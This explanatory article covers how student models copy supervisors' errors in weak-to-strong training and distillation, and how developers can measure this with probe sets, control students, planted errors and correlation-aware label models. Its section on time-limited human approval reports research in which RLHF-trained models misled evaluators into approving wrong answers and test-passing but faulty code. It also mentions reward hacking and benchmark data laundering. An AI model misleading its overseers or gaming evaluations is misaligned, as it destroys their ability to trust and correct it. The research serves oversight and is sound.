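EleutherAI suggests thinking of the effect in terms of evidence and prior belief. The supervisor's flawed rule fits the labels more closely than the true rule does, so the labels are better evidence for the flawed rule. But pretraining gives the student something like a strong prior belief in the true rule, and a limited amount of fine-tuning does not overturn it.

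Theorists have proposed several other advantages that might let a student beat its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, different regularisation, and stopping training before the student learns the supervisor's errors. It then examines whether the student needs any of these, starting with a case in which both models fit the same class of linear functions without regularisation.

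### Teacher hacking

In ordinary distillation the teacher is usually better than the student, so getting closer to the teacher ought to help. Tiapkin and colleagues tested how long it goes on helping. They needed a truth that they could measure exactly, so they appointed a third model, the *oracle*, and counted whatever it would write as correct. The experiment had three steps:

1. The oracle, a 3-billion-parameter version of the language model T5, answered a set of prompts. Both teacher and student received some initial training on its answers.
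2. The teacher wrote answers to a larger set of prompts, and the student trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on them. The main experiment used 200,000 news articles to summarise, a teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million.
3. On held-out prompts, Tiapkin and colleagues measured the student's distance from the teacher, which a developer could also measure, and its distance from the oracle, which a developer could not.

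The student trained on the same teacher-written answers 50 times. At first it moved closer to both the teacher and the oracle. Later it kept moving closer to the teacher but moved away from the oracle, so a plot of one distance against the other had a U shape. The same pattern appeared on translation and instruction-following tasks, and with two other training losses. The movement away from the oracle took many epochs to appear, and the distance from the oracle stayed stable when training lasted only one to three epochs.

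The problem disappeared, and both distances fell throughout training, when the student received fresh answers in each epoch, written either by the teacher or by the student and scored by the teacher. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute this to diversity. A student that trains repeatedly on a fixed set fits the teacher's probabilities ever more closely on the same sequences of words, whereas fresh answers keep changing the sequences. When only 10% of the training batches contained fresh student-written answers, the distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% the effect disappeared. Preparing two or three answers per prompt in advance also helped.

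Even with fresh answers, the student is trained to match its teacher, and a student that matched it exactly would be as far from the oracle as the teacher is. If the student starts out closer to the oracle than its teacher, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, moving towards the teacher will eventually make it worse.

### Whether the distance curve gives a warning

With fresh answers, the student's distance from its teacher fell roughly as a power law in the number of epochs, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With a fixed dataset, the curve departed from a straight line as teacher hacking set in. Tiapkin and colleagues propose this departure as a warning sign. It would be convenient because a developer can calculate it without any correct answers.

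The curve was of little use in their own experiment on diversity, which compared three fixed datasets with the same number of teacher-written answers. One used every prompt once, another used half the prompts with two answers each, and the third used a fifth of the prompts with five answers each. Training loss and distance from the teacher followed almost the same curves in all three runs, but the students trained on fewer prompts were further from the oracle. A developer who could see only those two curves would have had almost no way to tell which student had done worst.

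This makes the curve a poor guide to how much harm teacher hacking has done, but it does not refute the warning as a yes-or-no signal, since teacher hacking occurred with all three datasets. The effect of diversity varied by task, and in translation the number of prompts made almost no difference.

The warning also has practical weaknesses. Tiapkin and colleagues judged whether the curve bent by comparing it with a run on fresh data, which a developer with a fixed dataset may not have, and they give no threshold or false-alarm rate. Ordinary overfitting can also bend the curve, which is how they interpret a slight rise in the student's distance from the teacher when they distilled the 800-million-parameter teacher into a 77-million-parameter student. A bend is a good reason to test the student against correct answers, though the test is still worth running when the curve is straight.

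### Planting a known error

Measuring a student's distance from the truth gives an average over everything it writes, so it cannot show which mistakes the student has copied. In *ErrOPD*, Li and colleagues planted one mistake in their teachers, which closed a list one item early in about a fifth of outputs, so they could count that mistake exactly.

Their teachers graded text that the student had written, a method called *on-policy distillation*. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that this lets the teacher correct the student in situations that would never come up in the teacher's own text. The student also writes new answers at every step, which provides the fresh data that prevented teacher hacking.

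Fresh data did not stop the planted error from spreading quickly under the forward KL divergence, although the reverse form held it back. A simplified model of the decision to close the list shows how large the difference is. If p is the student's probability of closing it early and q is the teacher's, each form of training pushes the student towards the error with a strength proportional to

- forward: q − p
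- reverse: p(1 − p) [logit(q) − logit(p)], where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)).

With q at 20% and p at 0.07%, the forward push is almost fifty times as strong as the reverse push, because the reverse formula is multiplied by the small factor p. Similarly, Song and Zheng note that when the teacher grades only the tokens the student sampled, an alternative the student almost never writes receives little direct correction, even if the teacher prefers it.

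Li and colleagues tested this explanation by increasing the reverse form's update to the forward form's size at the list-closing decision, changing nothing else. The error then appeared in about 20% of one student's outputs and 24% of another's. Even tripling the reverse update there brought the error to 7% within 42 steps. The formula correctly predicts which form spreads the error, but its predictions of speed were wrong.

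To find out when the reverse form does pass on an error, the researchers prepared students that already made it at different low rates. By step 42, the error rate of a Qwen3 student that started at 0.05% had risen by only one percentage point, while that of a student that started at 0.11% had risen by almost 12. For a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%.

Such low error rates are easy to miss. A student that errs on 0.11% of its outputs has about a 41% chance of producing no errors in a test of 808 samples. A developer would need roughly 2,700 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

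A student can also learn a mistake that it never made at the start. Li and colleagues trained a student that often ran past the end of the list but never closed it early. A teacher with a planted error, closing lists early, corrected the student's frequent overruns, but the student also learned to close lists early in about 9% of its outputs. A teacher without the planted error corrected the overruns just as well without passing on the mistake. The two decisions share parameters, so training strongly against overruns also made the student more likely to close lists early when the teacher had the planted error.

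Some recipes extrapolate, pushing the student beyond the teacher in the direction it has already moved. With an extrapolation factor of 1.4, the rate of early closing in the same experiment reached about 95%, far above the teacher's rate.

**Errors that differ from the teacher's.** In another test, the teacher sometimes replaced a real product code with one specific invented code. After training with the forward form, no student produced the teacher's invented code in 2,400 outputs, but in 12% of outputs the student wrote a different code that was not in the input. It had learned to depart from the correct answer without learning what the teacher wrote instead. A copying rate that counts only identical wrong answers would be zero here, even though the teacher caused the errors.

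Developers often evaluate models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. After training with the forward form, 99.7% of the Qwen3 students' lists were valid under greedy decoding, but 13% of their randomly sampled lists closed early. An error that occurs in a fifth of samples or fewer is seldom the most probable choice, so greedy decoding rarely shows it. Greedy decoding did reveal some damage in two other model families.

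All these planted errors depended on a narrow choice, often a single token, and the runs were short. In a mathematics experiment with about 57 times the training budget, students trained with the reverse form adopted the teacher's natural phrases, even those they had rarely used before. The threshold may therefore apply only to isolated decisions in short runs.

### When students copy

Fresh data prevented the harm that Tiapkin and colleagues saw from repeated passes over the same answers, but it doesn't protect a student from a mistake that the supervisor also makes on new examples. Burns and colleagues' students lost accuracy before seeing any example twice, and Li and colleagues' students picked up the planted error from text they had just written.

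A better predictor of copying is how easily the student can produce the error. Large students were poor at reproducing the obscure mistakes of small models, but they quickly learned a rule based on question length and copied almost completely when the question contained the supervisor's answer. Under reverse KL divergence, a mistake could spread if the student already had a tiny tendency to make it. Under forward KL divergence, it could spread even without that tendency, so the training objective matters as well as the student.

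Copying also tends to grow with training. Some reverse-form runs in *ErrOPD* picked up the planted error only late in training, and the harm from repeated data took more than three epochs to appear, so a clean result early in training is weak evidence about the finished model. Average scores can hide copying too. The list-closing decision made up only 0.6% of the token positions in the student's text. Li and colleagues found that every forward-trained checkpoint with the error had a reverse-trained counterpart with similar or better task quality and far less of the error.

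### From models' errors to people's

It is uncertain whether students copy human mistakes in the same way. Language models spend most of pretraining predicting what people say, so human errors may be much easier for a student to reproduce than a small model's. The test that put the supervisor's opinion in the question is the extreme case of errors that are easy to reproduce. The threshold in *ErrOPD* also suggests that a student that learned a common misconception in pretraining may already make the mistake often enough for training to spread it. None of these experiments tested that directly.

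Burns and colleagues also worry that pretraining text already contains human answers to many of the test questions, which may make correct answers unusually easy to draw out. An image-recognition experiment partly addresses this. The student was built on DINO, a vision model that had learned from images without category labels, and its supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. It therefore improved on its supervisor without having seen the correct categories in pretraining.

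Human errors may also differ in structure from a small model's. A small model errs mainly because it lacks ability, while a person may err because they are tired, persuaded by confident writing, or biased towards one group. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that most weak-to-strong research assumes clean data, although real supervisors and unlabelled data often share misleading patterns linked to demographic groups or data collection methods. It proposes retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about, which will help only if that confidence tracks the truth better than the labels do.

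The "correct" answers in the reward-modelling experiment were themselves human preferences, so a student that overcame a bias shared by the human labellers would have scored lower for it. The low PGR shows that students recovered little of the improvement that training on human labels could have given them. It doesn't show whether they would correct the humans' own mistakes.

Burns and colleagues suggest testing the analogy by having people with limited knowledge, such as third-grade children, supervise strong models. EleutherAI, whose results varied considerably between datasets, concludes that even when a student happens to learn the right thing, developers have to verify this with answers more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

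## Questions whose answers do not come from the supervisor

A developer can run a small version of these hidden-answer experiments on their own model with a probe set, which is a set of questions answered independently of the supervisor and kept out of training. For each question, the developer records the independent answer, the supervisor's answer and the student's answer. Hara and Hino compare the same three answers in their analysis of distillation.

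### Building the set

The independent source can make mistakes, as long as they do not follow the same pattern as the supervisor's. For reading and judgement tasks, the best source is usually people with more time than the original annotators had. For code, the developer can run each program on many inputs. For mathematics, a proof checker can verify every step, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question. For forecasts and decisions, the developer can use the outcome, such as whether a complaint ended in a refund.

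Asking the same model twice does not produce an independent answer. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, had a language model write short messages to fit chosen answers, such as the department that should handle the message. The same model then read each message without seeing the chosen answer, and they kept the messages where its answer matched the chosen one. If the model makes the same error both times, the message passes this filter, and such errors end up in both the training data and the test questions. When a model from another family answered the 1,065 test questions, it disagreed with 3.5% of the answer key.

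Khan and Misri removed test messages that appeared word for word in the training data, but did not search for near-duplicates. A probe set needs stricter separation, including a search for paraphrases in both the supervisor's and the student's training data.

A random sample of questions shows how the student behaves on average but may contain few examples of the supervisor's worst mistakes, so the developer should add questions on the supervisor's suspected blind spots. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided inputs such as large numbers. For a coding model trained on judgements like these, the developer should add many problems where a wrong program fails only on large or complicated inputs. The developer should report results on the added questions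 in a separate column, because they do not estimate the student's average performance.

### The copying rate and its control

Overall accuracy and overall agreement with the supervisor can both hide the copying rate, the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats. Suppose two students answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the supervisor gets 100 of them wrong.

| | Student A | Student B |
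|---|---|---|
| Right where the supervisor is right (900 questions) | 850 | 890 |
| Right where the supervisor is wrong (100 questions) | 50 | 10 |
| Repeats the supervisor's wrong answer | 50 | 10 |
| Gives a different wrong answer there | 0 | 80 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 90% | 90% |
| Copying rate | 50% | 10% |

On yes/no questions there is only one wrong answer, so accuracy, agreement and the supervisor's error rate together determine the copying rate:

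copying rate = ½ + (agreement − accuracy) / (2 × supervisor's error rate).

For the student that learned to reverse double negatives, this gives ½ + (0.95 − 0.85)/0.4, or 75%. But some of the matches may be coincidences, as with the agreement figures of Burns and colleagues.

A *control student* shows how many matches would have occurred anyway. It starts from the same model and trains in the same way, but on labels from another source. The developer scores both students on the same list of supervisor mistakes and subtracts:

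excess copying = student's copying rate − control's copying rate.

Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) made this comparison in particle physics in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. A tagger is a model that estimates whether a jet came from a top quark or is background from a lighter quark or a gluon. They distilled six large taggers into five small ones and also trained each small one without a teacher. They set every tagger's threshold so that it accepted half of the real top jets, then counted the background jets it also accepted.

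The strongest teacher wrongly accepted about 310 of some 200,000 background jets. A small transformer distilled from it accepted 235 of the same jets, a copying rate of roughly 75%. The same transformer trained without a teacher still accepted 211 of them, or roughly 67%. The difference is 24 jets, or about 8 percentage points, so about nine in ten of the shared mistakes would probably have occurred without the teacher.

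Accuracy alone would have hidden the copying. Distillation cut the transformer's mistakes from 303 to 100 on background jets that the teacher correctly rejected, so its total fell from 514 to 335 even though it made more of the teacher's mistakes. In all 30 pairings of teacher and student, shared mistakes rose by between 6 and 67 jets, but distillation removed a larger number of other mistakes.

A student trained without a teacher is an imperfect control, because distillation exposes a student to the teacher's confidence as well as its errors. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared students of two teachers on background jets where the teachers disagreed. A student was more likely to accept such a jet if its own teacher had accepted it, which ties the extra mistakes to the particular teacher.

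The students also trained on the correct labels, which had a weight of 0.3 against 0.7 for the teacher's probabilities, so a student that learns only from its teacher might copy more of its mistakes. Distillation did the most harm on the 10% of top jets that the teacher was least sure of. The teacher mistook about half of these for background. Students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher on these jets, and distillation pulled students towards the teacher's mistakes. A supervisor's confidence can therefore help a developer find where the supervisor tends to be wrong.

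A single control can mislead, because training is partly random. Khan and Misri trained the same model on the same clean data with different random seeds. The runs had almost identical accuracy, about 86.9%, but two runs gave different answers to 9.5% of the test questions on average. Excess copying means little unless it exceeds the differences between several controls.

### How many questions it takes

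If c is the copying rate, the number of supervisor mistakes needed to estimate it within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / 0.05².

The required number of supervisor mistakes is largest when c is one half, at about 384. If the supervisor errs on 10% of questions, the developer needs about 3,840 random questions to find that many mistakes, and if it errs on 1%, about 38,400. A probe set of 1,000 random questions with a 10% error rate would contain about 100 supervisor mistakes and give a margin of about 10 points either way. If the copying rate is near 10% or 90%, 138 mistakes are enough for a margin of 5 points.

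Estimating the excess may not require more questions, because both students answer the same ones. Let d be the share of supervisor mistakes that exactly one of the two students repeats, and let x be the excess. The number of questions needed is 1.96² × (d − x²)/0.05². This is about 300 if d is 20% and x is 8 points, and about 760 if d is 50% and x stays the same.

Independent answers are usually the main expense, and developers can reduce it by using a second reference to choose which questions need them. Suppose the supervisor errs on 1,000 of 10,000 questions. The second reference disagrees with the supervisor on 800 of those, and also on 800 questions that the supervisor got right. Half of the 1,600 disagreements are supervisor mistakes. To collect 384 mistakes, the developer needs independent answers to about 768 of these questions instead of 3,840 random ones, which is a fifth of the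 cost.

This method misses the 200 questions on which both references give the same wrong answer. Many of these may be common misconceptions, which could be especially easy for a student to copy. If the student copies 40% of the mistakes that the second reference exposes and 90% of the shared ones, its true copying rate is 50%, but the disagreements alone give 40%. The developer can look for shared mistakes by checking a random sample of the 8,400 agreements, but only 2.4% of them are shared mistakes, so 500 checks would find about 12.

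### Errors inherited from a language model's labels

Named entity recognition is the task of marking the names in a text and labeling each by type, such as person or place. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) trained smaller models on labels written by large language models and tested them against clean labels. To trace the smaller models' errors, they also had the large language models label the test text and checked whether both made errors in the same places.

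| Student's error | Share of these errors in places where the language model also erred |
|---|---|
| Marked only part of a name, or too much text | 81.1% |
| Missed a name | 78.9% |
| Marked something that is not a name | 63.4% |
| Gave a name the wrong type | 55.1% |

These figures are shares of the student's errors, whereas a copying rate is a share of the supervisor's errors. If a student makes ten errors and eight match those of a supervisor that makes 1,000, the matched share is 80% but the copying rate is at most 0.8%. The figures also have no control. An unusual name may be hard for any model to spot, so some of the matches are probably coincidences.

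Other results from the same study are better evidence that the labels caused many of the errors. On four datasets, students trained on a language model's labels scored within about three F1 points of the language model, and 9 to 17 points below the same student trained on clean labels. F1 combines the share of names found with the share of marks that are right. In another experiment, Merdjanovska and colleagues used the clean labels to find every wrong label and excluded those from the loss. The student then scored close to one trained on clean labels, which it would not have done if the text itself had been the main difficulty.

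The mix of errors depended on the prompt as well as the model. When gpt-oss-120b labelled Wikigold, a dataset of Wikipedia text, false names made up 32% of its errors under one prompt and 64% under another. A developer who rewrites the labelling prompt therefore has a new supervisor and should measure copying again.

Knowing the type of error also helps with the repair. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested losses that ignored suspicious labels of particular types. In 9 of 12 sets of labels, the best of these losses targeted the most common type of error. A loss that used the same rule to ignore suspicious labels of every type often did worse than ordinary cross-entropy.

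### Approval from people short of time

When training rewards answers the supervisor approves of, a student can learn what makes an answer look right without copying any particular mistake. Wen and colleagues tested this with seven-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

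After the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, 35 people had up to three minutes to judge each of its answers to questions about a passage, and ten students had up to ten minutes to judge each of its programs. The answer key took longer to make. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the answer to each question, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests.

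| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model made for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so the higher approval did not reflect greater ability. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clearer structure made the bug easier to find. Spot checks are a weak defence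 against this because the developers who do them are also short of time.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much these results reveal about normal training. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, traces much of the effect to the code, which cut passages of about 5,000 tokens to 482, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward model never saw the passage. When they reran the original setup, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

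Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer model, adequate passages and written reasoning, and true accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the passages again, accuracy was much lower but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on the model or prompt.

Wen and colleagues reply that training software often makes such cuts, and that a reward model without the passage resembles a person with no time to read it. Their evaluators did approve more wrong answers, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. Still, the figures are poor evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people. They are better evidence that an answer key is useful, because the reward rose in both the faulty and the corrected runs, and researchers could tell which run had improved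 the model only by checking its answers against the key.

### Planting known errors

A developer can also put known mistakes into the supervisor's labels, train a student on those labels and look for the mistakes in the student's answers. This can rule out coincidence almost completely. For example, Li and colleagues planted an invented product code that appeared in no input and that the student never wrote before training, so any later appearance would have had to come from the supervisor.

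The test questions should include variants of the planted mistake. Suppose a developer reverses the labels on questions with double negatives. New double negatives test whether the student learned to reverse its answers to such questions, rephrased ones test whether the reversal depends on particular words, and single negatives test whether the student also reverses answers it should leave alone. The developer should also count wrong answers that differ from the planted one, like those in the product-code test.

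A developer can learn more by varying how often the teacher errs. Li and colleagues trained teachers that closed a list early in 48% or 78% of outputs, then trained students on them using forward KL divergence. At step 28, both groups of students made the error in 76% of outputs. By step 42, the rate had fallen to 25% for students of the teacher that erred less often and 63% for students of the other. A developer who tested only at step 28 would have concluded that the teacher's error rate made no difference.

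Khan and Misri varied the structure of the errors instead. They replaced 20% of the training labels with wrong ones, chosen either at random or by a fixed rule. The rule replaced each answer with the option that models trained on clean data most often confused with it. Random errors lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and the fixed swaps lowered it by 7.4. Random errors in 10% of labels had no detectable effect, but this was a single run and the loss could have been as large as 1.7 points.

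The swapped labels were consistent and plausible, so the experiment does not show which property caused the harm. Swapping each answer for a fixed but implausible option would help separate the two effects. Khan and Misri also trained only one student for each kind and level of error on the full dataset, and they chose the swaps using the test questions, which may exaggerate the gap. Their main measure was accuracy, but counting how often the student chose the swapped answer on new questions would have measured copying directly.

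Planted errors also test the probe set. If a student has clearly learned a planted error but the probe set shows no excess copying, the set is too small or does not cover that kind of question. The copying rate for a planted error is not an estimate of the rate for the supervisor's real errors, which may be easier or harder to learn.

### Wrong answers in the probe set

Many published benchmarks contain wrong answers, which makes them risky to use as probe sets without checking. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for these errors with a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. A question that strong models miss and weak ones get right, for instance, is suspicious. Of the questions Land flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the others. Some of the errors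 had been copied from an older dataset into newer benchmarks. A supervisor trained on the older dataset could share those errors, and a probe set drawn from the newer benchmarks would then count the supervisor's mistakes as correct answers.

Human preference labels have similar problems. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the test split of HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between pairs of responses. A language model acting as arbitrator confirmed 191 label errors, and three other models disagreed with the human label on 73 to 83% of them. At least two of three arbitrators confirmed 118 of the errors, and all three confirmed only 38, so the count depends heavily on how strict the arbitrator is. Language models may also share preferences that people do not have, which makes them doubtful judges of when a human label is wrong.

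A developer who picks questions because models fail them will collect more wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that about 41% of labels were wrong in a sample of ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that are difficult for image classifiers. Model judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark on long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently and got wrong. Checking such questions is an efficient way to find bad answers, but measuring the overall error rate requires a random audit.

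Checking answers by running code can also let mistakes through, because tests can miss errors. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites evidence that many patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench behave differently from the reference solution. It also cites an extended set of tests for HumanEval, which exposed wrong programs that the original tests had accepted.

A few wrong answers in the answer key can badly distort the measured copying rate. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions and the student copies 20 of those mistakes, a rate of 20%. If the key is wrong on 30 other questions that both answer correctly, the developer will count 130 supervisor mistakes and 50 copies, a rate of 38.5%.

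Comparing the student with a control student reduces this error. If the control shares 5 of the real mistakes and also answers the 30 questions correctly, its apparent rate is 26.9%. The excess is then 11.5 points, not far below the true 15. The developer can also recheck the 50 apparent copies by hand, which takes much less work than rechecking the whole set and would remove the 30 false ones.

### Leakage and repeated use

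The questions need to be absent from the teacher's training data as well as the student's. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2025) passed knowledge of a benchmark to a student through distillation steps that looked legitimate. A two-layer model scored up to 75% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, without acquiring any real ability to reason about them. They warn that researchers can do this by accident. In a probe set, such a leak can make the supervisor look more accurate than it is on new questions, so the student appears to have few mistakes to copy. If one teacher learned from another, every model in the chain needs to be checked for exposure to the questions.

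A probe set also becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between models. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true copying rate of 50%, and a developer tests each on the same 384 supervisor mistakes. If their chance variations are independent, the lowest measured rate will be about 45%. Checkpoints from one run usually vary together, which makes this error smaller, but further rounds of selection add to it. Automated researchers can make a set unreliable much faster because they can query a test server far more often than people do. The usual defence is to keep some questions sealed until the developer has chosen the final model, and to write new ones for the next model.

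## Disagreement between references

A second model's answers cost far less than a probe set, so developers often use them in place of independent answers. Developers can compare the student with its supervisor, the supervisor with a second supervisor, or two students trained on different supervisors. They can make these comparisons without knowing the correct answers, but how well the comparisons detect copying depends on how often the references make the same mistakes.

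### Three comparisons

When a student and its supervisor give different answers to a yes/no question, one of them is wrong. The student may have made its own error, but it hasn't copied one. When they agree, either both are right or the student has repeated the supervisor's wrong answer. Comparing their answers therefore rules out copied errors on the questions where they disagree, but it can't show how many of the agreed answers are copied errors.

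Comparing the supervisor with a second supervisor helps a developer choose questions for a probe set, although, as described earlier, it misses mistakes that both supervisors make. The comparison gives no information about the student.

Comparing two students can show that the labels caused a mistake. Suppose a developer trains two copies of one model, each on a different supervisor's labels, and the supervisors disagree on 80 of 1,000 yes/no questions. On 50 of these, each student gives its own supervisor's answer, so one student repeats its supervisor's mistake and the other avoids it. On 5, each student gives the other supervisor's answer, and on 25 the students agree. The labels cannot explain the 5 reversals, so these roughly measure chance variation between training runs. Subtracting them from the 50 leaves about 45 copied errors, though the developer does not know which student made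 which. Agarwal and colleagues used the same logic with their jet taggers. The count misses any mistake that both supervisors make, because both students may copy it and agree.

### How often two supervisors are wrong together

Suppose two supervisors each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly, and a developer trains a model only on the answers they agree on, hoping to remove most of the errors. If the supervisors' errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so the error rate falls from 10% to 1.2% among the agreed answers. If both are instead wrong on 6% of questions, both are right on 86%, and the error rate falls only to 6.5%.

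| Out of 1,000 questions | 90% accurate, independent errors | 90% accurate, 60 shared errors | 95.8% accurate, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 | 918 |
| One right, one wrong | 180 | 80 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 | 2 |
| Agreed answers | 820 | 920 | 920 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% | 0.2% |

A developer who knew that both supervisors were 90% accurate could calculate the shared errors from the agreement rate, but measuring their accuracy requires knowing the correct answers. Without those answers, 920 agreements fit the last two columns equally well, so the developer can't tell from the agreement count whether the error rate is 6.5% or 0.2%.

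Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate of shared errors into two parts. If p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from making the same mistakes. In the middle column of the table, ρ is about 0.56.

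They prove that unlabelled answers are not enough to identify the errors models share, much as unlabelled data is not enough to identify a student's gain. But they can count some of these errors by asking each model to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that both do so share a mistake, whichever claim is false. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. A developer can count those 6 without an answer key, but not the other 4, because there both models reject the true claim and their answers look the same as correct ones.

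Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on several kinds of claim. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair accepted were false on three datasets covering reading comprehension, inference and film reviews. Contradictions alone accounted for 2% to 11%. On simple factual statements, less than 3% were false. A model can answer opposite claims consistently and still often be wrong, so a contradiction count near zero does not show that its answers are right.

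### Label models

With three or more supervisors, developers often use a *label model*, which estimates each supervisor's accuracy from the pattern of agreement and weights its votes accordingly. Dawid and Skene introduced the standard version in 1979. It works as follows:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each supervisor's error rates against those answers.
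3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to supervisors with lower estimated error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

The method assumes that, given the correct answer, the supervisors err independently. For yes/no questions with equal error rates on both answers, this assumption is strong enough to give the accuracies by hand. Let Aᵢⱼ be the rate at which supervisors i and j agree, and let bᵢ be twice supervisor i's accuracy minus 1. Independence implies 2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = bᵢbⱼ, so three supervisors give three equations in three unknowns:

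b₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

If every pair agrees on 82% of questions, then b₁ is 0.8 and the estimated accuracy is 90%, which is right for independent supervisors.

Suppose instead that all three supervisors are wrong together on 6% of questions and each is wrong alone on another 4%. Every pair agrees on 92% of questions, so the formula gives each supervisor an accuracy of 95.8%, when the true figure is 90%. Three independent supervisors with 95.8% accuracy would be unanimous on 88% of questions, and each would be the odd one out on 4%. The developer observes exactly these rates, so the false assumption of independence fits the data perfectly. The label model then gives each unanimous answer about a 99.99% probability of being right, although 6.8% of them are wrong.

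Real panels show a similar gap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of their unanimous answers. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers.

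The loss of information has a simple formula. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli's nine had a correlation of 0.39 and were worth about 2.2. At that correlation no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

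Similar limits apply to judges that give scores. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) divide each judge's error into a part shared by all the judges and a part specific to that judge. Averaging the scores shrinks the individual parts but not the shared part, and disagreement between the judges measures only the individual parts. Finding the shared part requires an outside measure of quality or a further assumption. Noise in a single outside measure looks the same as an error shared by all the judges, so Afrin and Shihab suggest using two measures, preferably of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a judge from outside the panel.

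### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared several hundred models on the multiple-choice questions of two public leaderboards. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, and 42% of the time on HuggingFace, compared with 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so not all of this excess agreement comes from shared training or design.

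Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no public connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. A different company name is therefore weak evidence that a second reference is independent. When one model graded others in place of the answer key, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. A developer who uses a strong model to grade a weaker student could likewise overlook copied errors.

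Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because accurate models agree often even when their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. For accuracies a₁ and a₂ and k options, it is

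a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

For the two 90% accurate supervisors with 6% shared errors, observed agreement is 0.92 and expected agreement is 0.82, so CAPA is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. Unlike an older measure called error consistency, CAPA does not count two different wrong answers as agreement. Observed agreement can be computed without knowing the correct answers, but computing expected agreement requires both supervisors' accuracies.

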